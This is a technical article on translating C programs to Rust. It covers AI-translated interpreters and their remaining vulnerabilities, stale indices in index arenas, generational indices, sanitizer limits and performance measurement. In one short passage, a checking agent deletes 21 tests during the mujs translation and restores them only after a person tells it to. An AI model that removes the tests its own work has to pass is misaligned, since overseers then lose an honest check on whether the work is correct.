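Twelve of the 20 exploits ran on the release build without any error, which shows only that those inputs did no visible harm in that build. These include the exploit for CVE-2018-5759, one of the two vulnerabilities that remain. It used too little stack to crash the normal builds, but it crashed a special build with less stack. The exploit for CVE-2019-11412 also ran without error, although the translation still generates the faulty bytecode. In C, each pass through a certain kind of loop leaves an entry on a permanent stack of exception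 handlers. The Rust version discards its handlers when the function returns, so they don't build up between calls. Wang and colleagues count this vulnerability as eliminated, although a long enough loop within one call could presumably still collect entries.

They also point out that the model may have learned the public fixes for these vulnerabilities from its training data and applied them while translating. The most suspicious case is CVE-2019-11413, a stack exhaustion bug that the table lists as eliminated. The Rust code stops after 1,024 levels of recursion, but the C code that Reboot translated has no such limit. Repeating the experiment with newly invented bugs would show how much of the improvement comes from Rust itself.

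Wang and colleagues checked all the translations against two sets of tests. Reboot could use the provided tests while it worked. The researchers wrote the unseen tests separately and kept them hidden until the translation was complete.

| Interpreter | Provided tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| wren | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) |
| awk | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) |
| gnu-bc | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) |
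| mujs with the 20 vulnerabilities | 187 of 187 | 170 of 218 (78.0%) |
| mujs | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) |
| picoc | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) |
| pocketpy | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) |

The translation of mujs passes all the provided tests, which cover 88% of the lines in the C program, but it fails a quarter of the unseen tests. On the official JavaScript conformance suite, it passes 8,268 of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes, or 83.9%. The version with the 20 vulnerabilities passes 76.7%. Each figure comes from a single translation, and another run could give different results.

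Agents can also weaken the tests they have to pass. During the work on mujs, the checking agent removed 21 tests on the assumption that they needed features the interpreter didn't have yet, and a person had to tell it to put them back. In a translation that uses many RefCells, a deleted test could easily be the only one in which a callback changes the object that called it.

Wang and colleagues don't break down the failures on unseen tests by cause, so the number of borrow panics among them is unknown. Sorting the failed runs by panic message would give that number.

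## Testing index arenas for stale indices, and making them detectable

An index doesn't borrow a record or keep it alive, so an index arena avoids the borrow panics and leaking reference cycles of Rc-RefCell. For the same reason, the index doesn't change when the program removes or replaces the record.

### The session table with a free list

The earlier index version searched the whole array for an empty slot at each login. A larger program would normally keep a list of free slots instead:

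```rust
struct Table { slots: Vec<Option<Session>>, free: Vec<usize> }

impl Table {
    fn login(&mut self, user: &str, is_admin: bool) -> usize {
        let s = Some(session(user, is_admin));
        match self.free.pop() {
            Some(i) => { self.slots[i] = s; i }
            None => { self.slots.push(s); self.slots.len() - 1 }
        }
    }
    fn logout(&mut self, i: usize) {
        self.slots[i] = None;
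        self.free.push(i);
    }
}
```

Here is the usual run, with Ann's index stored in `current`:

| Step | Slot 0 | Free list | `current` | Using `slots[current]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann logs in | ann, not admin | empty | 0 | Ann's record |
| Ann logs out | empty | 0 | 0 | Panic at `unwrap` |
| Bo logs in | bo, admin | empty | 0 | Bo's record: admin |

`login` reuses the slot that `logout` freed last, so Bo's record goes where Ann's was. The PHP port that Li and colleagues warn about reuses slots in the same order, so the database key ends up in the slot the interpreter has just reclaimed.

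When several slots are free, the outcome depends on the order of the logouts. If Cy logs out after Ann, Bo gets Cy's slot and Ann's index still points to an empty one. Reusing the oldest free slot first would delay the wrong read but not prevent it.

This `logout` also has a version of C's double free. If the program calls it twice for Ann, slot 0 goes on the free list twice, and the next two people to log in get the same slot, so the later record overwrites the earlier one. `logout` can avoid this by checking that the slot is occupied before it does anything. But if Bo's record is in slot 0 by the second call, the check succeeds and `logout` logs Bo out.

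### Other ways to remove a record

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy have the indices 0, 1 and 2, other parts of the program have stored all three indices, and Ann then logs out.

| How the program removes Ann | Array afterwards | Ann's index, 0 | Bo's index, 1 | Cy's index, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `remove(0)` shifts the others down | bo, cy | Bo | Cy | Panic |
| `swap_remove(0)` moves the last record into the gap | cy, bo | Cy | Bo | Panic |
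| `slots[0] = None` | empty, bo, cy | Panic at `unwrap` | Bo | Cy |
| The same, and Dan then logs in | dan, bo, cy | Dan | Bo | Cy |
| It leaves the record in place | ann, bo, cy | Ann, logged out | Bo | Cy |

Shifting does the most damage because it breaks the indices of people who are still logged in, so Bo's requests now run with Cy's rights. `retain` also shifts records, and Fallin cites this kind of compaction as a case where all indices can become invalid while the type system still allows the program to use them.

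The panics in the table are easy to find in a test, but in production they may soon stop occurring. On a busy server, the next login fills the gap or the missing last position, and the stale index then refers to the new user instead of causing a panic.

Some arenas never free individual records. telex-tui's *Rust Patterns That Matter #8* describes a plain `Vec` of graph nodes that frees its memory only when the program drops the whole arena. This works well for short-lived data, such as the syntax tree of one file, but a session table on a long-running server would keep growing. A record takes 32 bytes on a 64-bit machine, so a million logins a day would add 32 MB daily, plus the names. Ann's old index would also still find her record, with the rights she had, unless logout marks the record as ended.

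### How much of the C bug is left

In Rust, `slots[current]` is well defined even when the index is stale, so the compiler can't optimize on the assumption that the bug never happens, as a C compiler may. The wrong read can only return a session, because the array holds nothing else, whereas a C allocator could have given Ann's memory to any part of the program. The bug is also repeatable because the free list is part of the program, so the same logins and logouts in the same order always produce the same wrong record.

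The program still shows the admin page to the wrong person, though. The bug is even harder to notice because the array holds only one type, so a stale index to a reused slot always refers to a complete and valid session. With a dangling C pointer, the program would sometimes read garbage and crash.

Rust programmers disagree about how serious this is. *Manually implementing a heap to overcome safety rules considered harmful*, a thread on the Rust users' forum, opens with the argument that such an array is a "virtual heap" with its own virtual raw pointers, and that a bad index can come from anywhere, whereas `unsafe` blocks at least show an auditor where to look. The replies counter that an index outside the array causes a panic, which is easier to debug than silent memory corruption. Fallin is closer to the critics, writing that indices merely sidestep the aliasing problem.

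*Arenas in Rust*, a 2025 essay, defends indices because their bugs repeat from run to run and because bounds checks stop an attacker from overwriting arbitrary memory. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, reproduced by frontpage, several commenters reply that an attacker may not need to overwrite arbitrary memory, because the arena itself may contain privileges or values that decide which function the program calls. One adds that the protections of the system's `malloc` don't apply inside an arena. Another says the only two really tough debugging problems they had met in Rust were both related to libraries that manage tables of indices this way. A defender answers that the damage is at least limited, unlike the damage from undefined behaviour.

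The critics have the better case about the session table. The forum replies are mostly about panics, but Ann's index no longer panics once Bo has logged in. The defenders are right that a stale session index can't directly corrupt anything outside the array, but the damage inside it can be as bad as in C.

### Why AddressSanitizer and Miri find nothing

AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector that comes with the main C compilers, should find the bug in the C program. According to *Tech-ASan* (2025), it replaces `free` with a version that marks the freed memory as off limits and holds it in a 256 MB queue before the program can reuse it. Bo's record therefore goes elsewhere, and the read through `current` hits marked memory and triggers an error report. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) notes that a program can escape detection if it frees enough memory to fill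 the queue, but the session program is far too small for that.

In the index version, setting the slot to `None` frees the memory that held Ann's name but not the slot itself, which is part of a vector that stays allocated. Bo's login writes a valid record there, and `current` reads it. AddressSanitizer also works on Rust programs, but it reports nothing here because the program reads and writes only live memory. Miri, an interpreter that checks Rust programs for undefined behaviour, reports nothing either because the program has none.

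Detectors made for Rust can check even less of this code. According to *LiteRSan* (2025), the earlier tools ERASan and RustSan save time by checking only raw pointers, pointers in unsafe code, and their aliases. A safe index arena may contain none of these. The paper's example is a use-after-free in which a cache keeps a raw pointer to a token and later returns the stale token. If a translator replaced that pointer with an index and the program reused the slot, the cache would return someone else's token and the tools would have nothing to check.

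A translation can therefore hide a bug that standard tools would have found in C. Before translating, it is worth running the C program's tests under AddressSanitizer and adding every use-after-free to the pointer inventory. A clean run on the Rust version is not evidence that it is free of stale indices. AddressSanitizer has the same limitation with C programs that manage their own pools of records. Li and colleagues mention CMASan, a tool that makes AddressSanitizer aware of custom allocators.

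### All of C's memory as one array

In the extreme case, a translator could put all of the C program's memory in one `Vec<u8>` and turn every pointer into an index. The program would contain no `unsafe`, but nearly all of C's memory bugs would remain, because only an access past the end of the `Vec` would fail.

WebAssembly works much like this. It is a compact code format that browsers and servers run in a sandbox, and C compilers can produce it. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) examines its "linear memory", a single array of bytes that contains the heap, the static data, and any local variables that are arrays or have their address taken. The program includes its own `malloc` and `free` to manage the array. It can't overwrite return addresses or code, because they are stored outside the array.

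An ordinary program crashes if it touches an unmapped page or writes to a constant. In linear memory, every position is valid and writable. The compilers that Lehmann and colleagues examined also left out stack canaries, which are values that reveal an overflow before a function returns, and the layout was the same on every run. They built three complete attacks:

| Where the program runs | The bug | What the attacker overwrites | Result |
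|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Stack buffer overflow in the image library libpng | An HTML image tag on the heap | The attacker's script runs in the page |
| Node.js server | Heap overflow that damages the allocator's records | The number that selects which function to call | The attacker's shell command runs |
| Wasmtime, a standalone runtime | Stack buffer overflow | Text constants | The attacker's data goes into a file of the attacker's choice |

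None of these attacks accesses memory outside the array. The program has permission to change the page, run commands or write files, and the attacker changes how it uses that permission. In native code, stack canaries stop the libpng overflow. Lehmann and colleagues found that a third of the functions in real WebAssembly programs use the unprotected stack in linear memory, and about half could be the target of an indirect call whose destination comes from linear memory.

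The three attacks use overflows, but the array doesn't prevent use-after-free bugs either. *Cage* (2024) lists three known use-after-free bugs that WebAssembly wouldn't stop, and proposes using Arm's memory-tagging hardware to catch such errors. *WebAssembly and Security* (2024), a review, reports a test in which 1,088 of 4,469 C programs with known buffer overflows behaved differently as WebAssembly than as native programs, partly because the canaries were missing. Another study, of 17,802 programs, found that differences in `malloc` and `free` also affected security.

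Detecting the bugs takes extra work too. In *Fuzzm*, Lehmann, Torp and Pradel (2021) had to add checks to the finished programs before random testing could find memory errors in them. Basic protections were still missing in 2026, when *Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* presented a tool that adds canaries and randomizes addresses. *Walma* (2026) is about attacks that control-flow checks miss because they change only the data a program bases its decisions on. The session table's `is_admin` is this kind of data.

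The arena of sessions is much safer than linear memory. An index can't point into the middle of a record, and a long user name can't spill into the next session because Rust stores it in a `String`. But a slot can still be reused, so a stale index may reach the wrong session. A translation that puts different kinds of objects into one shared arena loses some of this safety, because a stale index can then reach any of them.

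### Generational indices

*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) states the rule that slot reuse breaks. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) requires that the identifier of a new object must not occur anywhere else in the program's state. When Bo gets index 0, that number is still in `current`. A generational index follows the rule by adding a counter to the slot number:

```rust
#[derive(Clone, Copy)]
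struct SessionId { slot: u32, generation: u32 }

struct Slot { generation: u32, value: Option<Session> }
struct Table { slots: Vec<Slot>, free: Vec<u32> }
```

To insert a session, `login` takes a free slot or adds one with generation 0, and returns the slot number together with the slot's current generation:

```rust
fn login(&mut self, user: &str, is_admin: bool) -> SessionId {
    let slot = self.free.pop().unwrap_or_else(|| {
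        self.slots.push(Slot { generation: 0, value: None });
        (self.slots.len() - 1) as u32
    });
    let entry = &mut self.slots[slot as usize];
    entry.value = Some(session(user, is_admin));
    SessionId { slot, generation: entry.generation }
}
```

A lookup succeeds only if both generations match:

```rust
fn get(&self, id: SessionId) -> Option<&Session> {
    let entry = self.slots.get(id.slot as usize)?;
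    if entry.generation != id.generation { return None; }
    entry.value.as_ref()
}
```

`logout` makes the same check, empties the slot and raises its generation:

```rust
fn logout(&mut self, id: SessionId) {
    let Some(entry) = self.slots.get_mut(id.slot as usize) else { return };
    if entry.generation != id.generation || entry.value.is_none() { return; }
    entry.value = None;
    if let Some(next) = entry.generation.checked_add(1) {
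        entry.generation = next;
        self.free.push(id.slot);
    }
}
```

Ann logs in and gets slot 0, generation 0. Her logout raises the slot's generation to 1, so when Bo logs in, he gets slot 0, generation 1. Looking up Ann's old index now returns `None` because its generation, 0, doesn't match the slot's. A second logout with that index does nothing, so it can't put the slot on the free list again or log Bo out.

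The counter can overflow. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values, so a slot that the program reuses a million times a second runs through them in about 72 minutes. At a hundred reuses a second, this would take over a year. If the counter starts again at 0 after overflowing, Ann's index matches whichever session is in the slot at that moment. The free list makes overflow more likely, because someone who logs in and out repeatedly tends to get the same slot each time.

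The code above uses `checked_add` to avoid the problem. When a slot reaches the highest generation, `logout` leaves it empty and never puts it back on the free list, which wastes one slot every 4.3 billion reuses. A plain `entry.generation += 1` would normally wrap silently in a release build. A 64-bit counter would last more than 500,000 years at a million reuses a second.

According to its Docs.rs page, the *generational-arena* library uses one counter for the whole arena instead of one per slot, so removals from any slot bring the counter closer to its limit. A reply in the forum thread suggests a `HashMap` that identifies each object by a new, higher number. The reply relies on Rust's overflow check to stop the numbers from wrapping, but release builds disable that check by default, so they can wrap here too.

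A generation changes only when the program removes the object through the arena. If a "switch user" function wrote Bo's name and rights into Ann's record, the generation in her index would still match. The check also can't detect an index stored in the wrong field. Li and colleagues, whose PHP interpreter uses a generational arena for PHP references, counted how many of the 56 logical violations in the C engine broke each of their rules. In 32, a value was no longer live or had a wrong reference count. In 20, two variables shared a value that should have been separate, and a generation check would accept the shared value because it is live. The remaining rules concern lost sharing and writes to the wrong values, and some violations broke several rules.

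### Keeping an index with its own arena

A program with several arenas can also use an index on the wrong one. Generations don't reliably catch this. If a server keeps web sessions and API sessions in two tables of the same type, the first session in each gets slot 0, generation 0, so one table can accept an index from the other.

If the arenas hold different types, giving each its own index type is enough to prevent mixing up their indices. telex-tui's example has `struct NodeId(usize)` and `struct EdgeId(usize)`, so passing an edge's index where a function takes a node's is a compile error. The wrapper adds no run-time overhead. If its field is private to the arena's module, code outside that module can't make an index from an arbitrary number. But two arenas of sessions would still share one index type.

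Llogiq (2019), in *Arenas vs. Indices*, separates arenas of the same type by giving the arena and its indices a common lifetime:

```rust
struct Idx<'a>(u32, PhantomData<*mut &'a ()>);
```

The `PhantomData` field takes up no memory. It makes the lifetime `'a` invariant, so the compiler may neither shorten nor extend it to make two types match. If every arena has its own lifetime, code that uses an index from one arena with another doesn't compile. In Llogiq's version, the lifetime couldn't leave the block of code that created the arena, and records in the arena couldn't contain indices to each other, which ruled out trees. Docs.rs' *Crate compact_arena* describes a library that lets records contain such indices by creating the lifetime differently. The library still doesn't let threads share an arena through an `Arc`, the thread-safe version of Rc.

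Fallin's deferred borrows would build the connection into the language. A deferred borrow is a bookmark that the program turns into a real borrow only at the moment of use. Its type includes the name of the variable that holds the container:

```text
let r: SessionRef/web = web.deferred(0);
web.push(session("bo", true));    // allowed, r is not a borrow yet
r.def_borrow(&web)                // Ann's record
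r.def_borrow(&api)                // type error
```

Rust doesn't have types like `SessionRef/web`, so Fallin imitated them with a tag type for each place in the code that creates a container. This is weaker, because all containers created by the same line in a loop get the same tag. As a test, Fallin changed a processor simulator of about 6,000 lines to refer to its cores this way. The change affected about 200 lines, nearly all of them function signatures and field types.

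How a deferred borrow deals with removal depends on the container:

| Container | Allowed changes to its structure | What a deferred borrow stores | Result of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Vec` | Adding and removing | An index | A reference or `None` |
| `AppendOnlyVec` | Adding | An index | Always a reference |
| `FrozenVec` | None | A real pointer | Always a reference |

A deferred borrow is guaranteed to reach the right object only if the program hasn't removed that object in the meantime. With the ordinary `Vec`, the `None` comes from a bounds check, which wouldn't catch a reused slot. The append-only version prevents stale indices by never removing anything, so a session table would keep growing. Fallin also suggests a container that tracks outstanding references and prevents their objects from being deleted. Ann's logout would then have to wait for her last request to finish.

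*Precise Reasoning About Container-Internal Pointers with Logical Pinning* (2025) uses a correctness proof to track which parts of a container are borrowed. This needs no change to the language, but someone has to write the proof.

| Remedy | Reused slot | Arena of another type | Another arena of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain `usize` | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Separate index types | Missed | Compile error | Missed |
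| Lifetime shared with the arena | Missed | Compile error | Compile error |
| Generational index with its own type | Lookup fails | Compile error | Missed if slot and generation match |
| Deferred borrow, append-only | Can't happen | Compile error | Compile error |

For most translated programs, a generational index with its own type is the best choice. It works in ordinary Rust, allows removal, and can replace a C pointer in a struct field without adding a lifetime to every type that contains it.

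Another approach is to clear every stored index to an object when the program removes that object, but it is easy to miss one. *Fat Pointers for Temporal Memory Safety of C* (2022) describes the same weakness in C tools that overwrite dangling pointers after a `free`. These tools find pointers stored in memory but miss those in registers. A `logout` that resets `current` would likewise miss a copy of the index in a local variable of a function that is still running.

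### Deciding what a failed lookup means

When a lookup returns `None`, the program still needs to do something sensible. This check looks reasonable but lets Ann in:

```rust
if table.get(current).is_some_and(|s| !s.is_admin) {
    return refuse();
}
admin_page()
```

The code refuses people who have a session without admin rights. Ann has no session any more, so the condition is false and the program continues to the admin page. The generational index has detected the stale index, and the outcome is the same as in C. A `match` makes the missing case visible:

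```rust
match table.get(current) {
    None => ask_to_log_in(),
    Some(s) if s.is_admin => admin_page(),
    Some(_) => refuse(),
}
```

The right response to a stale index depends on the operation. A page request can send the user to the login form. An audit log that skips an entry because the session has gone loses the record, so it should store the user's name instead of looking it up later. The *generational-arena* library offers both `get`, which returns an `Option`, and indexing with square brackets, which panics if the object is missing. Brackets are reasonable where a stale index can only be a programming error, provided that a panic doesn't take down the whole server.

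Tests with old inputs from the C programs show that a clean error is often possible. In the JavaScript interpreter that Wang and colleagues translated, several inputs that used to corrupt memory now end in an ordinary syntax error, because the Rust code had to handle the missing value. In the PHP rewrite by Li and colleagues, 158 of the 173 old attacks run normally, the other 15 end with a PHP error message, and none causes a panic.

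### Tests that delete, reinsert and look again

A test for stale indices has to remove an object, insert another and then use the old index. Tests that only add objects, or remove them at the very end, never reuse a slot. The expected result can't come from the C program, because it may well print "admin page" here.

To tell objects apart reliably, the test also needs a serial number in every record, which `login` takes from a counter that only goes up. Names aren't enough, because Ann may log out and log in again. Her old index would then find a session named "ann", and the test would pass even though it is a different session, perhaps with different rights.

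```rust
#[test]
fn ids_reach_their_own_session_or_nothing() {
    let mut table = Table { slots: vec![], free: vec![] };
    let mut issued = vec![];         // id, serial number, logged in?
    for n in 0..100 {
        let id = table.login("ann", false);
        issued.push((id, table.get(id).unwrap().serial, true));
        if n % 3 == 0 {
            let k = n / 2;           // log out an earlier session
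            table.logout(issued[k].0);
            issued[k].2 = false;
        }
        for (id, serial, live) in &issued {
            let found = table.get(*id).map(|s| s.serial);
            assert_eq!(found, live.then_some(*serial));
        }
    }
}
```

After every step, the test looks up each index that `login` has ever returned. The lookup must return the right serial number if the index belongs to a current session, and nothing otherwise. The generational table passes. With plain indices, the test fails in the second round, when the new session takes the slot of the session that just logged out. The test would also catch a `logout` that shifts records, because lookups for people still logged in would return the wrong serial numbers. Choosing logins and logouts at random would cover more sequences.

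This tests the arena, but the stale indices in a real program are in its own fields and variables, so the tester should write a test for each index in the pointer inventory that calls the program's functions. In the session program, Ann logs in and becomes current, she logs out, Bo logs in, and the test then requests the admin page through `current`. If other slots are free, the test has to log in enough people to fill them all, or Ann's old slot may stay empty.

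It also helps to run the existing tests with slot reuse turned off, which takes one changed line in `login`:

```rust
let reused = if cfg!(feature = "no-reuse") { None } else { self.free.pop() };
```

If the arena never reuses removed slots during tests, every stale index leads to an empty slot, and an `unwrap` panics at the line that used the index, even if the test was written for something else. AddressSanitizer similarly delays the reuse of freed memory by holding it in a queue, but that queue has a default limit of 256 MB. Leaving slots unused doesn't help if the code skips empty slots without reporting them, or if removing a record shifts the others to new indices.

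Counter overflow needs its own test. To avoid running four billion logins, the test can set a free slot's generation to `u32::MAX`, log Ann in and out, and then log Bo in. Bo should get a different slot. If Bo gets the same slot with generation 0, the counter has wrapped, and an index from the slot's first session would now reach Bo's record.

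## Measuring the cost in time and memory

Clones, Rc-RefCell and index arenas all add work that the C program didn't do. A clone copies data, an Rc-RefCell keeps counters, and an array checks every index. But a translation can also be slower than its original for reasons that have nothing to do with these patterns, and the session table contains one. Its clone version logs Ann out with this line, and the Rc-RefCell version only adds a `borrow()`:

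```rust
sessions.retain(|s| s.user != "ann");
```

In C, `login` puts each new record at the front of the list, and `logout` stops at the first match. If Ann was the last to log in, the C program compares one name. In the Rc-RefCell version, `retain` always goes through the whole vector, so with 100,000 sessions it compares 100,000 names. (It also removes all of Ann's sessions if she has several, whereas C removes only the newest.) Timing the two programs would show a large slowdown, which a reader could easily blame on reference counting instead of the full scan.

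### A measuring procedure

The two programs have to do the same work, so the first step is to compare their outputs on the benchmark inputs. The interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated fail between 8% and 38% of the unseen tests. *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation* (Henriksson, 2026) describes about 40 attempts to translate bioinformatics software to Rust with AI agents. Its guide for translators recommends treating any difference in speed as a possible fault, because a translation that is too fast may be incomplete.

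The C and Rust programs should be compiled at the same optimisation level. C code compiled with `-O3` should be compared with a Rust release build, since a plain `cargo build` produces unoptimised code. The compilers should also use the same version of LLVM, the library that both clang and Rust's compiler use to generate machine code. *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust* (Crane and Sen, 2024) describes a Rust port of the C video decoder dav1d. The C decoder ran about 3% slower when built with Clang 18 instead of Clang 17, which is about half of the final slowdown reported for the Rust version.

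In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed programs with unusual care. They ran the C and Rust programs in pairs on one isolated processor core, alternated which went first, and fixed the processor's clock speed. They repeated short tasks so that each measurement lasted at least half a second. After five warm-up rounds, they collected 30 pairs, removed outliers and took medians. If the ratio between the two programs' times varied by more than 3%, they repeated the batch.

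A simpler version for Linux needs four commands, where 100000 is the number of sessions:

```text
hyperfine --warmup 5 './table_c 100000' './table_rust 100000'
/usr/bin/time -v ./table_rust 100000      # peak memory
perf stat -e instructions,cycles ./table_rust 100000
perf record ./table_rust 100000           # then: perf report
```

`hyperfine` finishes timing one program before it starts the other, so another run with the order reversed is worthwhile. The second command reports the "maximum resident set size", the most physical memory the program occupied at any time.

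The tester should repeat the measurements at several sizes, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. If the Rust program takes 1.2 times as long as the C program at every size, each operation probably takes a little longer. If the ratio grows with the input, the Rust program is doing more operations or copying more data. The extra work from the `retain` line would show up in these tests, but not in a test with ten sessions.

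Instruction counts help explain a slowdown, but they can't replace timing the program. A program's CPU time is the number of instructions it executes multiplied by the average number of clock cycles per instruction and the length of a cycle. In one of Yuan and colleagues' benchmarks, the hash function XXH32, the Rust program executed only 0.475 times as many instructions as the C program, but each took 3.417 times as many cycles on average, so the Rust program took 62% longer.

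A profile from `perf record` shows which functions take the time. Expensive clones are fairly easy to recognise there, as calls that allocate and copy memory. Reference counts, borrow checks and bounds checks are harder to find, because the compiler usually builds them into the surrounding function as a few extra instructions. The profile then only shows that the function is slow. To measure their share, the tester has to take one pattern out and time the program again:

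| Pattern | Replacement for the measurement | Can it stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | A borrow, or an Rc if the borrow doesn't compile | Yes, if the tests pass |
| RefCell around a small field | `Cell` | Yes |
| Rc-RefCell around a whole record | A raw pointer | No |
| Index | `get_unchecked`, which skips the bounds check | No |
| Generational index | The same arena without the generation check | No |

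The versions with raw pointers or `get_unchecked` need `unsafe`, so they should be used only for testing. Each pattern should be restored before the next is removed. The overheads measured for each pattern may not add up to the total, because removing one check can allow the compiler to optimise code around another.

### Rc-RefCell in a skip list

In *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*, Davis, Pai and Palit (2026) carried out this kind of replacement for Rc-RefCell. Their program is a skip list, a sorted linked list with extra links that let a search jump over many nodes. One Rust version links the nodes with Rc-RefCell and the other uses raw pointers. Both fill the list with up to 5 million nodes, then remove some and search for others.

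| Phase | Operations | Raw pointers | Rc-RefCell | Increase | Extra time per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 7.5 million | 15.80 s | 18.43 s | 16.6% | 0.35 µs |
| Remove | 3.75 million | 8.07 s | 9.35 s | 15.9% | 0.34 µs |
| Search | 5 million | 4.66 s | 5.19 s | 11.2% | 0.11 µs |

The Rc-RefCell version executed 1.7 to 2.0 times as many instructions for the same number of comparisons. At each node, the program raises and lowers a reference count and checks a borrow flag twice. These operations all write to the node, even during a search that doesn't change the list.

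The time rose much less than the instruction count because a skip list spends most of its time waiting for memory. The processor can't fetch a node until it has read the address from the previous one, and it does much of the extra counting while it waits. Average instructions per cycle rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. A program whose records are already in the processor's cache waits less, so the counting could increase its running time by a larger percentage.

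FerroScope, the team's AI-assisted tool for diagnosing slow Rust code, also found two missed optimisations. The compiler stored some handles to memory and reloaded them at every step, and it reloaded some links because it couldn't rule out that another pointer had changed them. Together these accounted for an estimated 15% to 20% of the extra instructions but only a few percent of the running time. Most of the overhead comes from reference counting itself, so a better compiler could not easily remove it.

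The nodes were also larger, at 64 bytes instead of 40, because the standard library's Rc and RefCell add a strong count, a weak count and a borrow counter, each taking 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. Memory moves into the cache in blocks, commonly of 64 bytes, and the larger nodes' most-used fields were more often split across two blocks. In the removal phase, second-level cache misses rose by 21%.

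The same arithmetic gives the size of a session on a 64-bit machine. The table leaves out the allocator's bookkeeping for all versions and, for the Rust versions, the text of the user name, which has its own block of memory.

| Version | Bytes per session in the table | Bytes for `current` |
|---|---|---|
| C | 48, including the name | 8 |
| Clone | 32 | 32, plus a copy of the name |
| Rc-RefCell | 64: record and counters 56, handle 8 | 8 |
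| Plain index arena | 32 | 8 |
| Generational arena | 40 | 8 |

For a million sessions, Rc-RefCell adds 32 MB to the table and generations add 8 MB. Neither would matter much on a server. The relative overhead is larger for small records, since a node holding only a number and one link would grow from 16 bytes to 40.

Both Rust versions of the skip list were faster than the C program in every phase. The Rc-RefCell version took between 68% and 75% of C's time on the AMD machine and between 93% and 96% on the Intel machine. It executed about twice as many instructions as C but had fewer cache misses. Davis and colleagues suspect that the processor prefetches too much data for the C code, pushing useful data out of the cache, but they could not turn prefetching off to check. A comparison with C alone would have suggested that Rc-RefCell does not slow the program down.

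The experiment shared data only within a single thread. Programs with several threads need locks or atomic values in place of RefCell, and the main slowdown can then come from waiting. When Crane and Sen put locks around shared structures in the video decoder, threads that used different parts of the same structure blocked one another, so Crane and Sen had to split the structures. For single values they used atomics, which on common processors load and store with the same instructions as ordinary values. They avoided operations that read and update an atomic in one step, because those were noticeably slower.

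### Bounds checks and index arenas

For array indices, Davis and colleagues used a modified Rust compiler that leaves out the bounds checks. The figures below are running times relative to C, so 1.40 means the Rust program took 40% longer.

| Program | AMD, with checks | AMD, without | Intel, with checks | Intel, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Selection sort | 2.93 | 0.99 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
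| Merge sort, iterative | 1.44 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| Merge sort, recursive | 1.68 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.15 |
| Quicksort | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

The bounds checks themselves add little running time. Quicksort executes over 60% more conditional branches in Rust than in C, yet it is only 2% to 7% slower. A bounds check almost always has the same result, so the processor predicts it correctly and doesn't have to wait.

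The large slowdowns arise when a check prevents the compiler from optimising the code around it. Selection sort repeatedly looks for the smallest remaining number:

```rust
for j in i + 1..arr.len() {
    if arr[j] < arr[min_idx] { min_idx = j; }
}
```

`min_idx` starts as `i` and only ever takes values that `j` has had, so it is always within the array. The compiler doesn't detect this and keeps the bounds check on `arr[min_idx]`, which can exit the loop through a panic. In C, the compiler saves instructions by handling four elements per pass, but it doesn't do this in Rust because of the possible panic exits. As a result, the Rust program executes 2.18 times as many instructions.

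In merge sort, the bounds checks prevent a different optimisation. The program repeatedly writes the smaller of two numbers to `arr[k]`. The C compiler uses a conditional move, an instruction that picks one of two values without a jump. In the Rust code, the write appears once for each outcome of the comparison. The compiler can't merge the two writes because each has its own bounds check, with its own line number for the panic message. It therefore keeps a jump, and the processor has to predict which number is smaller. It predicts wrongly about 18 to 21 times as often as in C.

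Davis and colleagues extended the compiler so that the program tests, before entering a loop, whether all the loop's bounds checks will succeed. If they will, the program runs a copy of the loop without them. Otherwise it runs the original loop, so a bad index still panics at the same point. On the AMD machine, this reduced selection sort from 2.95 times C's time to 1.00 and the iterative merge sort from 1.43 to 0.91. It did not speed up matrix multiplication, where the relevant length changes on every pass.

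A programmer can do something similar by hand. In the video decoder, Crane and Sen cut each slice to the needed length before a loop. The same technique works for counting the administrators among the first `n` sessions:

```rust
let first = &sessions[..n];
let mut admins = 0;
for i in 0..n {
    if first[i].is_admin { admins += 1; }
}
```

If the program checks the length once before a loop, the compiler can drop the bounds checks inside it. Iterators can also remove these checks. Davis and colleagues' recursive merge sort in Rust took 1.68 times as long as C on AMD with indices, and 0.85 times as long with iterators.

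These results apply only a little to index arenas, because the C versions of these programs also use array positions. The benchmarks therefore measure the overhead of checking an index, not of using one in place of a pointer. An arena lookup also has to find the start of the array, calculate the record's address, and check whether the slot is occupied and has the right generation. Slicing the array before a loop rarely helps, because the index comes from a field that could hold any number.

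PageRank, which ranks the members of a social network by following its links, is the closest of the five to an arena. Removing the checks eliminated 40% of its slowdown on AMD and just over half on Intel. Davis and colleagues suspect that the Rust version's 8-byte indices added memory traffic, but they don't explain the rest. An arena could avoid this traffic by storing 32-bit indices, which take half the space of a C pointer on a 64-bit machine. Its records also lie next to each other, which may reduce cache misses. Timing a third version of the skip list, with its nodes in an arena, would show the net effect directly.

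A request looks up `current` in the session table once or a few times, which takes nanoseconds, while sending a page over a network takes milliseconds. So the generation check from the previous section would be very hard to detect in any benchmark of the whole server.

### Clones that copy too much

The cost of a clone depends mostly on its size. Suppose each session needs the site's access rules, which take up 1 MB. The C program stores a pointer to one shared copy, and a translation clones it:

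```rust
struct Session { user: String, rules: Vec<u8> }

for user in users {
    sessions.push(Session { user, rules: rules.clone() });
}
```

With 10,000 users, the loop copies the 1 MB of rules 10,000 times, for a total of 10 GB. At 10 GB per second, a plausible speed for one processor core, this takes about a second. Memory is the bigger problem because the program keeps all the copies. The C program needs 1 MB for the rules and 80 KB for the 10,000 pointers.

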